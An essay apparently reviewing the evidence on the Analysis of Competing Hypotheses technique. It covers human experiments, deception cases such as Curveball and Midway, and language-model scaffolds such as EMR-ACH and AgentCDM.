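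If people are biased, those who give an explanation many points should rate the next batch of evidence as more favourable to it. The correlation between points and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later papers quote a result that appears only when the participants are split by experience. Among those who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those with analyst experience, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

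This is weak evidence. The 0.77 figure comes from five people. The researchers did not recruit participants for their experience and learned only by luck that half of them had some. Their significance test treated 45 observations as independent, although each of the five people supplied nine. The ACH group also rated each item on reading it, while the other group rated all 60 at the end, so the groups differed in more than the method.

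When participants without ACH saw meaning in an item that the researchers considered neutral, they took it as support for the hypothesis in 61 of 78 cases. ACH users made this kind of mistake slightly more often, but they took the item as support only about half the time (53 of 101). As the evidence changed, ACH users also raised their score for friction from 22.9 points to 31.6, while the other group's score fell from 30.2 to 28.5. Heuer hoped for this sort of open-mindedness, but with twelve people in each group the difference may be chance, and both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end.

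Whitesmith tested ACH again in 2019. According to Karvetski and Mandel, that experiment found no reduction in confirmation bias or in serial position effects, where the order of the evidence sways the conclusion.

### Does it improve accuracy?

Nobody knows for certain what happened on the Iowa, so that experiment could not show whether ACH leads people to the right answer. Mandel and colleagues could test this because their case, about a detainee from one of four tribes, has an answer that can be calculated. Of their 50 British analysts, 25 had just taken a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The other 25 worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. Both groups received the four tribes' shares of the population and twelve clues about the detainee, such as his age and language, with the percentage of each tribe that had each characteristic. If the clues are independent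 within each tribe, the probability that the detainee is Conda is 46 per cent, Dengo 31, Bango 15 and Acanda 8.

The average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without. Random numbers would have given a gap of 0.33. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. So the experiment makes a large benefit on this task very unlikely, but it doesn't establish that ACH did harm. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without. That difference might also be due to chance.

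Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all twelve clues and repeated the population shares would have had an average error of about 0.095. Dhami and colleagues went through the same analysts' written workings and found that 13 of the 25 in the control group had used the population shares, compared with only 3 of the 25 ACH users. The eight steps don't mention prior probabilities, which matter a great deal in this case. The Acanda are the most likely tribe based on the clues alone, at about 36 per cent, but they become the least likely once their 5 per cent share of the population is taken into account.

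The scoring rule can also produce ties with these clues. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 when only 10 per cent of its members would fit a clue, −1 when 25 per cent would, and no minus when 40 per cent or more would. All four tribes then score −7. Adding +1 at 75 per cent and +2 at 90 per cent would still leave three tied. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH users had ties in their final ranking, compared with 3 of the 16 control analysts who ranked all four tribes. Nine of the ACH users named the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in either group.

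ACH did help analysts judge which clues were useful. Each analyst rated the usefulness of the twelve clues, and the researchers compared those ratings with how much each clue improved the chance of picking the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. Rating each clue against all four tribes evidently taught people which ones mattered. Yet the people who judged the clues best were more accurate than the rest only in the control group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH draws attention to the evidence one item at a time but then combines the items poorly, which wastes what the analyst has learned. They had not predicted this finding and call their explanation speculative, although it is consistent with the arithmetic.

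They also corrected the answers afterwards. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100 per cent reduced the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total cut of 61 per cent. The same procedure cuts the error of random answers by almost as much, 59 per cent, because they converge on 25 per cent for every tribe, which has an error of 0.135. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the tribes, which averaging cannot do for random answers.

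### What people do when they use ACH

A defender of ACH could reply, with some justification, that these analysts weren't really using it. Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 had followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 had counted evidence on both sides. Only one had applied the rating scale consistently. In the control group, 16 analysts had drawn a matrix of their own accord, 14 of them with the layout that ACH prescribes. The experiment therefore compared ACH as newly trained analysts practise it with what similar analysts do unprompted, and the two approaches partly overlapped.

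Following the method more strictly might have made the ratings more consistent, and a language model that used code for the arithmetic could probably follow it that strictly. But this would not have supplied the missing prior probabilities, and many of the people who broke the scoring rule were using information that the rule leaves out.

Karvetski and Mandel made it harder for participants to depart from the method. They randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates either to use no set technique or to work through an online version of ACH, in which they entered each rating in turn, saw its score, and added up the column. The participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and two informants. The evidence was deliberately vague. The check might describe the suspect as "likely" to be a street artist, and each informant had separate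 grades for reliability and for the credibility of the information, on a scale that NATO uses.

There was no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether participants' answers were consistent with the probabilities they had assigned to the terms and grades before seeing any cases. Someone might say that "likely" means 75 per cent, that an informant with top grades is right 95 per cent of the time, and that one whose reliability nobody can judge is right 55 per cent of the time. If the background check points to a street artist, the odds that the suspect is one are 3 to 1. When the ungraded informant agrees, they rise to about 3.7 to 1. When the top-graded informant then says the suspect is in a gang, the odds fall by a factor of 19, which leaves a 16 per cent chance that he is a street artist.

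ACH users came no closer than the control group to the answers implied by their own numbers. Both groups were far too cautious. The probabilities calculated from their numbers were on average 33 percentage points from 50 per cent, while the probabilities they gave, adjusted to sum to 100, were only 13 points away. The six cases formed three pairs, and the second case in each pair was the first with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without. The gap between the groups was small and just short of significance, but it was the opposite of what one would expect from a method meant to make reasoning orderly.

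The ACH ratings also gave weight to uninformative sources. An informant who is right half the time gives no information, so their claim should receive the same rating under both hypotheses. Instead, it moved the scores in the direction of the claim, with about 30 per cent of the effect of a perfectly reliable informant. ACH did not prevent this error, which may be how people treat bad sources in general. Karvetski and Mandel could not check this because they did not collect ratings from the control group.

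The layout of the matrix may matter too. In a more recent experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university chose between two hypotheses using twelve items of evidence already rated for consistency. Some saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, some saw them as rows, and some read a paragraph about each. The researchers set the ratings so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first hypothesis and those who gave weight to opposing evidence would choose the second. Most people who saw the hypotheses as rows chose the second, while most in the other two groups chose the first. Layout did not affect whether people considered the evidence's credibility.

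This is one result from one task, with participants who were mostly about twenty years old and untrained in analysis. Part of the proposed explanation is that human eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down, which would not apply to a language model. The other part is that a row layout presents everything about one hypothesis before the next, which might apply because a model also reads a table in some order.

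### The case for the method

Heuer's main claim was that ACH makes analysts spend time on explanations they would otherwise neglect, and that they commonly come away less sure of themselves, not that it produces accurate probabilities. The experiments provide surprisingly little evidence on this, because in nearly all of them the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues mention earlier work with 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses than people using two other techniques, but the sample was small and some of the comparison group already knew ACH. The totals of 177 and 154 per cent in the detainee experiment might reflect the effect Heuer described. If ACH persuades people to take each alternative more seriously without taking the others less seriously, the total will rise. They would be more open-minded in a sense, but this would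 not help them choose between the hypotheses.

The matrix also leaves an audit trail, so a reader who disagrees can find the cell where the disagreement starts. Dhami and colleagues could compare the final conclusion with the preceding work for all 25 ACH users, but for only 16 of the control group, because the other nine had used no scoring system that anyone could check. That is an advantage for ACH, but the conclusion matched the matrix for only 16 of its 25 users, while it matched the workings for all 16 of the controls who could be checked. Heuer allows analysts to overrule the matrix, provided that they go back and add whatever it left out. If they overrule it without doing so, the matrix records reasoning that did not produce the conclusion, and a reader could easily take it for the real reasoning. The same problem arises when a language model fills in a table and then answers on other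 grounds.

Supporters can also cite a 2017 review in which Stephen Coulthart judged the method effective and called the evidence for it "highly credible". Mandel and colleagues, who quote this, object that the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and had equivocal results. In the thesis behind the review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart was more cautious, calling his evaluation of twelve techniques "a modest attempt".

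Accounts of the earliest favourable result differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in 2000 and found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues call the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve one of Folker's problems but not the other.

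A later review, *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Coulthart's. It covers six experiments and finds "little to no overall benefit on judgment quality" and possible harm, though it allows that parts of the method may be useful. It advises agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on both the detainee and the graffiti experiments, so the case against ACH depends rather heavily on one group of researchers. Whitesmith's result makes it somewhat less likely that the findings are specific to that group.

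The objection I would expect a working analyst to raise is that real intelligence doesn't arrive as twelve percentages on a sheet of paper.

In real intelligence work, evidence is vague, hypotheses overlap, and analysts aren't given the population shares. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with murky evidence when it fails with clear evidence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Heuer designed ACH for problems too large to hold in one's head. A tool for managing sixty conflicting documents might show no benefit on a task that fits on a page.

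Other evidence answers the objection better. The Iowa case had sixty items and conflicting expert testimony, and the participants with analytic experience showed no measurable benefit from ACH, though there were only twelve of them. The graffiti cases had vague language and doubtful sources, and ACH did not help there either. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in a book by Whitesmith, pools earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or order effects work differently in intelligence problems than in others. ACH may still help experienced analysts who spend weeks on a large case, but no experiment has tested this.

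### No one was trying to mislead them

All of these experiments measured bias, consistency or accuracy, and none included an adversary. Mandel and colleagues told their analysts that the detainee had taken a truth serum, so that they would not worry about deception. Karvetski and Mandel told participants that the informants had never communicated with each other. In the Iowa experiment, most of the evidence was reliable.

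The order of the Iowa evidence, which favoured two explanations early on and counted against them later, was the closest any of the tests came to manipulation. An interested party could create the same effect by controlling which documents arrive first, and ACH did not significantly reduce the influence of first impressions. The graffiti experiment suggests another possible weakness. If a worthless informant has 30 per cent of the effect of a reliable one, three or four worthless informants could cancel out a reliable one, and they are much easier to recruit. But the test cases were not written to produce a particular verdict, whereas an adversary who knew the scoring rule could choose evidence to suit it.

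## Competing hypotheses when some evidence is planted

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) began as a tool against deception, but most of its steps correct the analyst's own habits. An analyst may read the evidence correctly and still be deceived, because if someone has planted part of it, carefully weighing all of it leads to the conclusion that person wanted. Suppose the owner of the paint factory forges a laboratory report showing no toxins in the river. A councillor with a grudge against the factory might throw the report away unread and so avoid being deceived, while a fair-minded one would enter it in the matrix as strong evidence that the factory is innocent.

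In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, Heuer (1981) argued that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. The target tends to interpret even contrary evidence from leaks and channels the deceiver doesn't control as consistent with those beliefs. Reducing bias should therefore help against deceivers who rely on it, but it won't help with a forgery that an unbiased reader would also believe.

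### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi codenamed Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. As Prados recounts in *The Record on Curveball* (2007), the Germans shared his claims with the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA in translation. The Germans would not let the CIA question him, and only one American official met him before the war.

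Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. American intelligence agencies had previously said that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they said that it did, relying mainly on Curveball for their claims about mobile production plants. Four months later, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the plants to the United Nations Security Council and said that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the plants had ever existed.

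Curveball eventually admitted to The Guardian that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right," he said, according to RFE/RL.

The corroboration was weaker than Powell's audience would have supposed. Three other people had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his story in October 2003. Satellite images confirmed that some buildings Curveball described were real, but as a CIA officer objected at the time, this showed only that he had been there. He would have known the buildings whether or not they housed a weapons programme, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. When troops found two suspicious trailers in 2003, officials showed Curveball photographs and he recognised some of the components,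 but this was just using him to corroborate his own story. Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

An analyst who gave each of the source's reports its own row in an ACH matrix would have counted nearly a hundred items against the true hypothesis, that Iraq had no mobile plants. Only a few facts would have supported it, such as satellite images of a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used. The choice of rows would have determined the result before anyone asked whether the source was lying.

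Curveball's story also affected judgments about chemical weapons, of which he claimed no inside knowledge, because confidence in one programme raised confidence in the other. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes the presidential inquiry's conclusion that being "seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human sources.

### What three agreeing reports are worth

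In this invented example, two explanations for the dead fish start out equally likely: the hot spell killed them (H1) or the factory did (H2). The council has three laboratory reports that point to the hot spell. An honest report would point to the hot spell 80 per cent of the time if H1 is true and 20 per cent of the time if H2 is true, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of H1.

If the laboratories worked independently, the reports together give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if the council learns that all three reports repeat the results from a single set of samples, it has one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1 even if the samples are genuine.

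Now add a 20 per cent chance that someone fabricated the result, whichever explanation is true, and assume that a fabricated result always points to the hot spell. If H1 is true, the council would see this result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84. If H2 is true, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. The ratio falls to 2.3 to 1.

An innocent owner has little reason to forge anything, so it may be more realistic to assume that fabrication happens only if the factory is guilty. If the chance of fabrication in that case is 30 per cent, the probability of seeing the evidence is 0.80 if the factory is innocent and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if it is guilty, a ratio of 1.8 to 1.

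| What the council assumes | Probability of the evidence under H1 | Probability under H2 | Odds for H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent, honest reports | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| One honest source, repeated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source, 20% chance of fabrication either way | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| One source, 30% chance of fabrication only under H2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |

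Learning that the reports were copied from one source divides the odds by 16, while suspecting that source of fabrication only about halves them again. A council with limited time would do better to trace where its documents came from than to guess which authors are lying.

More reports don't necessarily help either. Suppose the laboratories took separate samples and honest ones are each right 80 per cent of the time, but a guilty owner has a 30 per cent chance of controlling all of them. If three laboratories all blame the hot spell, their results favour the hot spell by about 1.7 to 1. If ten do, the results favour the factory by about 2.8 to 1. This is because ten honest laboratories would all blame the hot spell only 11 per cent of the time, even if it was the cause, whereas an owner who controlled them would make sure they did. The calculation assumes that honest laboratories make their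 mistakes independently, which real ones might not.

Allowing for forgery can also make the council less accurate. If the three reports were independent and honest, a council that made the assumptions in the last row would arrive at a probability of 65 per cent instead of 98.5. The council would also struggle to justify 30 per cent, or any other figure, as the chance of forgery, but leaving forgery out of the calculation amounts to setting that chance at zero, which is harder to justify.

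### Deception as a hypothesis

An analyst can add a column to the matrix for "we are being deceived", but inconsistency scoring works badly for that column. A clever enough deceiver could have produced any item of evidence, so no item counts against deception and its score stays at zero. Preferring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it then ranks deception first, or tied for first, in every case, including cases with no deception. The advice in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* not to reject deception merely for lack of evidence is sound, but an analyst who follows it and scores this way can never reject deception.

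Bayes' theorem handles the column better, because it requires a prior probability and penalises vagueness. If a deceiver might equally well have planted any of twenty stories, the hypothesis of deception gives the one that turned up only a 5 per cent chance. To assign that story a higher probability, the hypothesis has to specify who is deceiving the council, what they want it to believe and which documents they could have touched. "The owner is guilty and forged the laboratory report" is specific enough to be wrong, because it predicts that samples the owner never handled will look worse than the ones he sent.

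The deception researcher Barton Whaley made a more general prediction, quoted in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, that "every deception creates at least two incongruities". One concerns what the deceiver hides and the other what they show in its place. A forger in the fish case would have to hide the real samples and invent a clean one, which might leave a gap in the factory's sampling log and a laboratory with no record of the test. Nobody can check that *every* deception leaves such traces, since the most successful ones go undetected, but investigators can still use the rule to decide where to look.

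The Iraq case shows the harm a deception hypothesis can do when it makes no predictions. Analysts considered deception by the Iraqi government but not by their informant, Curveball. When satellite images showed a wall where he had described trailers driving, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. In a memorandum, the CIA took years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". This was plausible because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but failing to find the plants apparently confirmed the idea, just as finding them would have.

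### A process for detecting deception

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004), of the American research organisation MITRE, set out to adapt ACH to detect deception. They begin with four errors that analysts make. Analysts miss anomalies or dismiss them as irrelevant. They blame anomalies on gaps in collection or mistakes in processing. When they take an anomaly seriously, they usually fail to recognise it as a sign of deception. And when they suspect deception, they fail to connect it to the adversary's larger goals or test it against all the evidence. The handling of Curveball doesn't fit this list very well, because the analysts noticed the wall and thought of deception, but suspected the wrong party.

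Stech and Elsässer's worry is that ACH could make analysts *easier* to deceive. They think it encourages people to ask how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and to forget how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. In their example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infer that it is enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a country might even release it on purpose to frighten its neighbours. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the prior probability of enrichment is 10 per cent, and that krypton turns up 90 per cent of the time with enrichment and 50 per cent of the time without. Detecting it raises the probability only to about 17 per cent. (The chemistry is shaky, since radioactive krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent fuel and not of enrichment, but the reasoning holds.)

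This is a fair warning about how people use ACH, though perhaps not about Heuer's instructions. Pope and Jøsang (2005) reply in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* that Heuer's wording is general enough to allow reasoning in either direction. They agree that an analyst has to consider both the case where a hypothesis is true and the one where it is false.

The modified process, which Stech and Elsässer call ACH-CD, starts by generating hypotheses, which must include deceptive courses of action. For a military situation, software works out plans that would achieve the adversary's possible goals. For a broader question, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme, analysts supply the hypotheses and the software adds "other" so that the list is complete. For each hypothesis, analysts then estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis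 were true and if it were false.

Next, the software builds a Bayesian belief network, a model that links hypotheses to the events they would cause, and those events to what analysts observe. The middle layer of events separates what happened from what someone reported. This separation matters for what Stech and Elsässer call local and global deception. Local deception, such as an agent inventing a story for money, affects one channel. Global deception is coordinated and has to affect many events and channels over time, so it should leave a consistent pattern. An analyst may be unable to tell fog from a smokescreen in a single satellite image.

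Finally, the process looks for observations that would help show whether a hypothesis is true. It compares how probable each event is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. It then uses the ratio to sort events into those an adversary would have to hide, those an adversary might fake, and those that reveal nothing. Analysts can then direct their collectors to look for the first group. The list often includes absences, which people are poor at noticing. This step seems to me the most valuable because it turns a general suspicion into a list of places to look.

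### The Midway test case

Stech and Elsässer applied the process to the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 Japan sent a fleet to capture Midway Island and destroy what was left of the American carrier force. American codebreakers had reconstructed over 90 per cent of the plan, and the carriers were waiting. Deceptive radio traffic had convinced the Japanese that the carriers were still in the South Pacific. In its planning exercises, the Japanese navy had considered that the Americans might be surprised and respond, be surprised and not respond, or lie in ambush. Japanese war games in early May had put American carriers on the fleet's flank, but an umpire's ruling kept the officers from planning properly for it. The Japanese had therefore already considered an ambush, and their failure came at a later stage.

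In a simple tally of 18 items of evidence, evaluated as in ordinary ACH, nine counted against a surprised response, six against no response and seven against an ambush. Since ACH favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, the Japanese should have concluded that the Americans would do nothing. In the ACH-CD version the totals were nine, eight and seven, which narrowly favoured the ambush. But that lead depends on a scout's sighting of American carriers within 150 miles on the morning of the battle, about two hours before American bombers struck. Without that item, the ambush and no response tie at seven each.

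The radio traffic from the South Pacific was part of the deception, yet it has its own row in the matrix as evidence against an ambush. Another row records the Japanese carrier force's estimate, on 3 June, that no strong American carrier force was near. This treats the deceived navy's own conclusion as fresh evidence, and the same will happen in any matrix if nobody checks what each entry is based on.

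The belief network gave a much more striking result. Stech and Elsässer gave prior probabilities of 70 per cent to a surprised response, 20 per cent to no response, 9 per cent to an ambush and 1 per cent to anything else. When they entered only the signs of possible deception, such as the absence of carrier sightings after 17 May, the probability of an ambush rose to over 85 per cent. When they entered all the evidence, that probability rose from 10 per cent in April to 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June.

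To move from 9 to 98 per cent, the evidence has to be about 500 times as probable under an ambush as under the alternatives. The evidence in the tally is nowhere near that strong. The strength comes from probabilities that Stech and Elsässer supplied six decades later, for evidence they had selected knowing how the battle ended. They showed that software can represent a deception and will give a strong warning if someone enters suitable numbers, but not that a Japanese analyst would have entered those numbers in May 1942. They mention experiments on detecting deceptions but give no results. A proper test would also need cases with no deception, to measure how often the process raises a false alarm.

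Stech and Elsässer mention the paper's most convincing method in a footnote. The Americans used it to confirm that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The island's garrison announced in an uncoded signal that it was short of water, and the Japanese intercepted this and reported that AF was short of water. That report would have been almost impossible if AF were anywhere else, so it nearly settled the question on its own. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint in the Coral Sea in late May might similarly have revealed that the carriers had left. They take the idea of such experiments from R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in intelligence during the war.

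### Discounting doubtful sources

Pope and Jøsang's version of ACH uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. A later paper by Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, applies this to the reliability of sources. Suppose a "fairly reliable" source, with a reliability of 0.6, calls a claim "almost certainly true", which means 0.95 belief and 0.05 disbelief. Multiplying both by 0.6 gives 0.57 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.40 becomes uncertainty. If the uncertainty is split evenly between belief and disbelief, the claim has a probability of 77 per cent.

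Agreement between sources then reduces the uncertainty, from 0.40 to 0.25 when a second source has the same grades. In the paper's full example, a third, more reliable source calls the claim only "likely", and the combined opinion is 0.66 belief, 0.22 disbelief and 0.12 uncertainty.

The rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent. If an analyst used it on ten copies of the first report, the uncertainty would fall to 0.06 and the probability would rise from 77 to 92 per cent, even though the copies add no information. Pope and colleagues call a hidden common source an even worse problem than a long chain of intermediaries, but they offer no way to detect such a source.

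Discounting also treats a liar as if they were only unreliable. It moves the probability of a claim back toward its starting value but never past it, so it can't reproduce the example in which agreement among ten laboratories became evidence against the factory's innocence. Pope and colleagues recommend judging reliability by a source's past record. This is sensible for honest sources, but a deceiver can tell the truth for years so that one later lie is believed. Pope and colleagues do note that reliability depends on the subject. A former mafia hitman, for example, may be a good informant on most things but worthless on anything that implicates his family. The factory's owner may likewise be accurate about paint production but unreliable about leaks.

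Pope and colleagues' best argument against standard ACH is that it discards evidence that could reveal a deception. Analysts delete items that barely distinguish the hypotheses, but a deceiver concentrates on faking or hiding the strong indicators and may find it hard to control many weak ones. Pope and colleagues therefore keep the weak items and measure how much the evidence about each hypothesis conflicts. They treat high conflict as a possible sign of deception or of a missing hypothesis.

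This seems to contradict Stech and Elsässer, who expect a coordinated deception to be highly consistent. Both can be right, because planted evidence should agree with itself and conflict with whatever the deceiver failed to reach. A single score for the whole file could miss this conflict if the planted items heavily outnumber the others, so it is better to compare the channels a suspect could control with the ones they couldn't. Pope and Jøsang implemented their method in working software, but the later paper uses hypothetical examples to show how deception might be detected, and says it is not a complete solution.

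### What a protocol would need

A protocol for handling planted evidence has to record who first made each claim, who passed it on and who could have altered it. That record must stay attached to the claim. One of the sources who supposedly corroborated Curveball had been identified as a fabricator in a notice, but the notice was not attached to his report, so analysts had to remember it. A scaffold could store the source with every rating and recalculate the result whenever a source is discredited.

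The protocol should then group the claims by origin before scoring them. In the fish case, the sixteen documents from the council's files may be less independent than they look. A newspaper article might quote the owner, and a consultant's letter might rely on the factory's samples. If so, the article and the letter belong in the same row as the owner's documents. Wording is a useful but not conclusive clue to shared origin, since honest witnesses can describe the same thing in the same words and a careful copyist can rephrase.

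The model should form a separate hypothesis of deception for each party with a motive, give it a prior probability, and state what would count against it. For each document, the model could estimate how probable the document would be if it were genuine and how probable it would be if that party had planted it. The model should do this for the farmers and the council as well as the factory, or the protocol will be biased against the factory.

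Finally, the protocol needs evidence that the suspected manipulator doesn't control. Travel records showed that Curveball was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident at a weapons plant that killed twelve people. The CIA had these records by January 2004, but that was ten months after the invasion. A model that works from a fixed file can't fetch such records, but it can name the missing item that would best distinguish honesty from deception and give a less confident estimate until someone finds it. The council could ask for all forty water samples, or test fish that its own staff had frozen in August.

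## Language models using a matrix of competing hypotheses

Anyone who builds a scaffold for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has to decide where the hypotheses come from, how the model rates the fit between the evidence and each hypothesis, and what turns the ratings into a verdict.

### Who fills in the matrix

Developers mostly skip Heuer's first step, listing the hypotheses. In *GroundWork* (2026), a tool for analysts, the analyst writes the rival judgments, and the software finds evidence and rates each piece against all of them. One worked example compares two opposing five-year forecasts about reliance on China for magnets. Much of the evidence described problems common to both forecasts, so it did little to show which was more likely. This is useful for an analyst to know, but one scenario without a known outcome can't show that the tool improves forecasts. Most of the other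 systems below take their hypotheses from the options in a multiple-choice test, from a fixed list of outcomes, or from answers that other models have already given.

A model can fill in the whole matrix in one answer or rate each cell in a separate call. Separate calls make it harder for the model to fit the ratings to a verdict, but the council's twenty documents and three explanations would require 60 calls.

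### The EMR-ACH formula

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, break the work into many small ratings. Their pipeline, EMR-ACH, reads ten news articles and picks one outcome from a short list, such as peace, tension or violence between two countries. The model starts by proposing indicators, which are observable signs that should be much more common under one outcome than under another. With three possible outcomes it proposes nine. The score for an outcome h is then

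Score(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Iⱼₕ

where i runs over the articles and j over the indicators. Aᵢⱼ is the model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how strongly article i shows indicator j. Iⱼₕ is how strongly that indicator points to outcome h. The model chooses one of five labels, from "strongly implies" to "strongly disconfirms", and code converts the label to a number between 1 and −1. The weight dⱼ stands for diagnosticity, and code calculates it as the variance of the indicator's I values across the outcomes. An indicator that points equally to every outcome has a variance of zero and drops out, which automates Heuer's advice to delete evidence that fits everything. The pipeline picks the outcome with the highest score and gives no probability.

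This scoring fixes the fault that Mandel and colleagues found in ACH, since it counts evidence for an outcome as well as evidence against it. Like ACH, it has no term for prior probabilities. The weights cause a new problem. Suppose the five labels are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and the council is choosing between the factory and the hot spell. Toxins in the water strongly imply the factory (1) and strongly disconfirm the hot spell (−1). The variance, which is used as the weight, is therefore 1, and one article that clearly reports toxins puts the factory 2 points ahead. Low oxygen weakly implies the hot spell (0.5) and is neutral about the factory (0). Its variance is 0.0625, so an article that reports it puts the hot spell ahead by only 0.0625 × 0.5, or about 0.03. It would take 64 reports of low oxygen to cancel one report of toxins.

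With two hypotheses, an indicator's effect grows with the cube of the gap between its two I values, because the formula multiplies I by the variance, which is proportional to the square of the gap. If the labels stood for logarithms of likelihood ratios and the reports were independent, the effect under Bayes' theorem would be proportional to the gap, and four reports of low oxygen would be enough.

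A manipulator could exploit this by planting one article that reports a highly diagnostic sign. Copies of the article would help too, because the formula adds up articles even if they share a source. Withheld evidence, however, has no effect. If no article mentions an indicator, Aᵢⱼ is zero, so the 31 missing water samples would change nothing unless the model happened to propose "samples are missing" as an indicator.

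The basic pipeline makes about 30 calls per question and costs roughly 20 times as much as asking the model directly. Rating ten articles against nine indicators takes 90 ratings, so the pipeline must request several in each call. An optional extension assigns an advocate to each outcome and has a judge pick the winner, at about 60 times the cost of a direct question. The judge's choice overrides the matrix's score.

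Nobody yet knows whether any of this works. In May 2026, the draft by Aperstein and colleagues listed the accuracy of EMR-ACH and of every method it was compared with as "TBD", and they do not appear to have published a completed run since. In the draft they nevertheless explain "the gains" and conclude that structured frameworks outperform free-form reasoning. Their one relevant result comes from a pilot with 79 questions, in which two ordinary ways of prompting the model were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer, which was right 83 per cent of the time.

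The planned headline measure also needs fixing. The draft recasts every question as whether the status quo will hold or change, then reports accuracy only on the questions where it changed. A system that always predicted change would therefore score 100 per cent.

The draft also overstates the human evidence. It credits the 2019 study by Dhami, Belton and Mandel with finding that ACH reduces selection bias "when applied rigorously". Only 5 of the 25 analysts using ACH in that study followed the method's scoring rule, so the study provides little evidence about rigorous use.

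### AgentCDM: a prompt and a trained model

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the persuasion experiments in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, report results in *AgentCDM*. Several copies of a model answered multiple-choice questions, and a decision model then read the answers and settled on one. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

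In the ACH version, the decision model was prompted to list the hypotheses, pool the evidence, fill in a matrix, check its ratings for bias, prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and then try to overturn that choice. The model did all of this in its own text, without outside documents, so its evidence came only from the other answers and its own memory.

| Accuracy (%) | One model alone | Decision model, plain prompt | Decision model, ACH prompt |
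|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models, three tests | 65.9 | 66.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4 on MMLU | 84.7 | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 on MMLU-Pro | 69.0 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 |

The ACH structure raised scores by about two points on average, and the gain came from the easier tests. On MMLU-Pro, the five models averaged 48.0 with the ACH prompt and 48.6 with the plain one. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, scored 4.8 points lower there with the ACH prompt than when answering alone, and 7 points lower than with a plain prompt that gave it the same answers to read. Zhao and colleagues do not investigate why, but rating evidence against up to ten options may have given a good model more chances to make mistakes. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The ACH prompt also requires much more writing than the plain one, so even the small average gain might come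 from extra computation.

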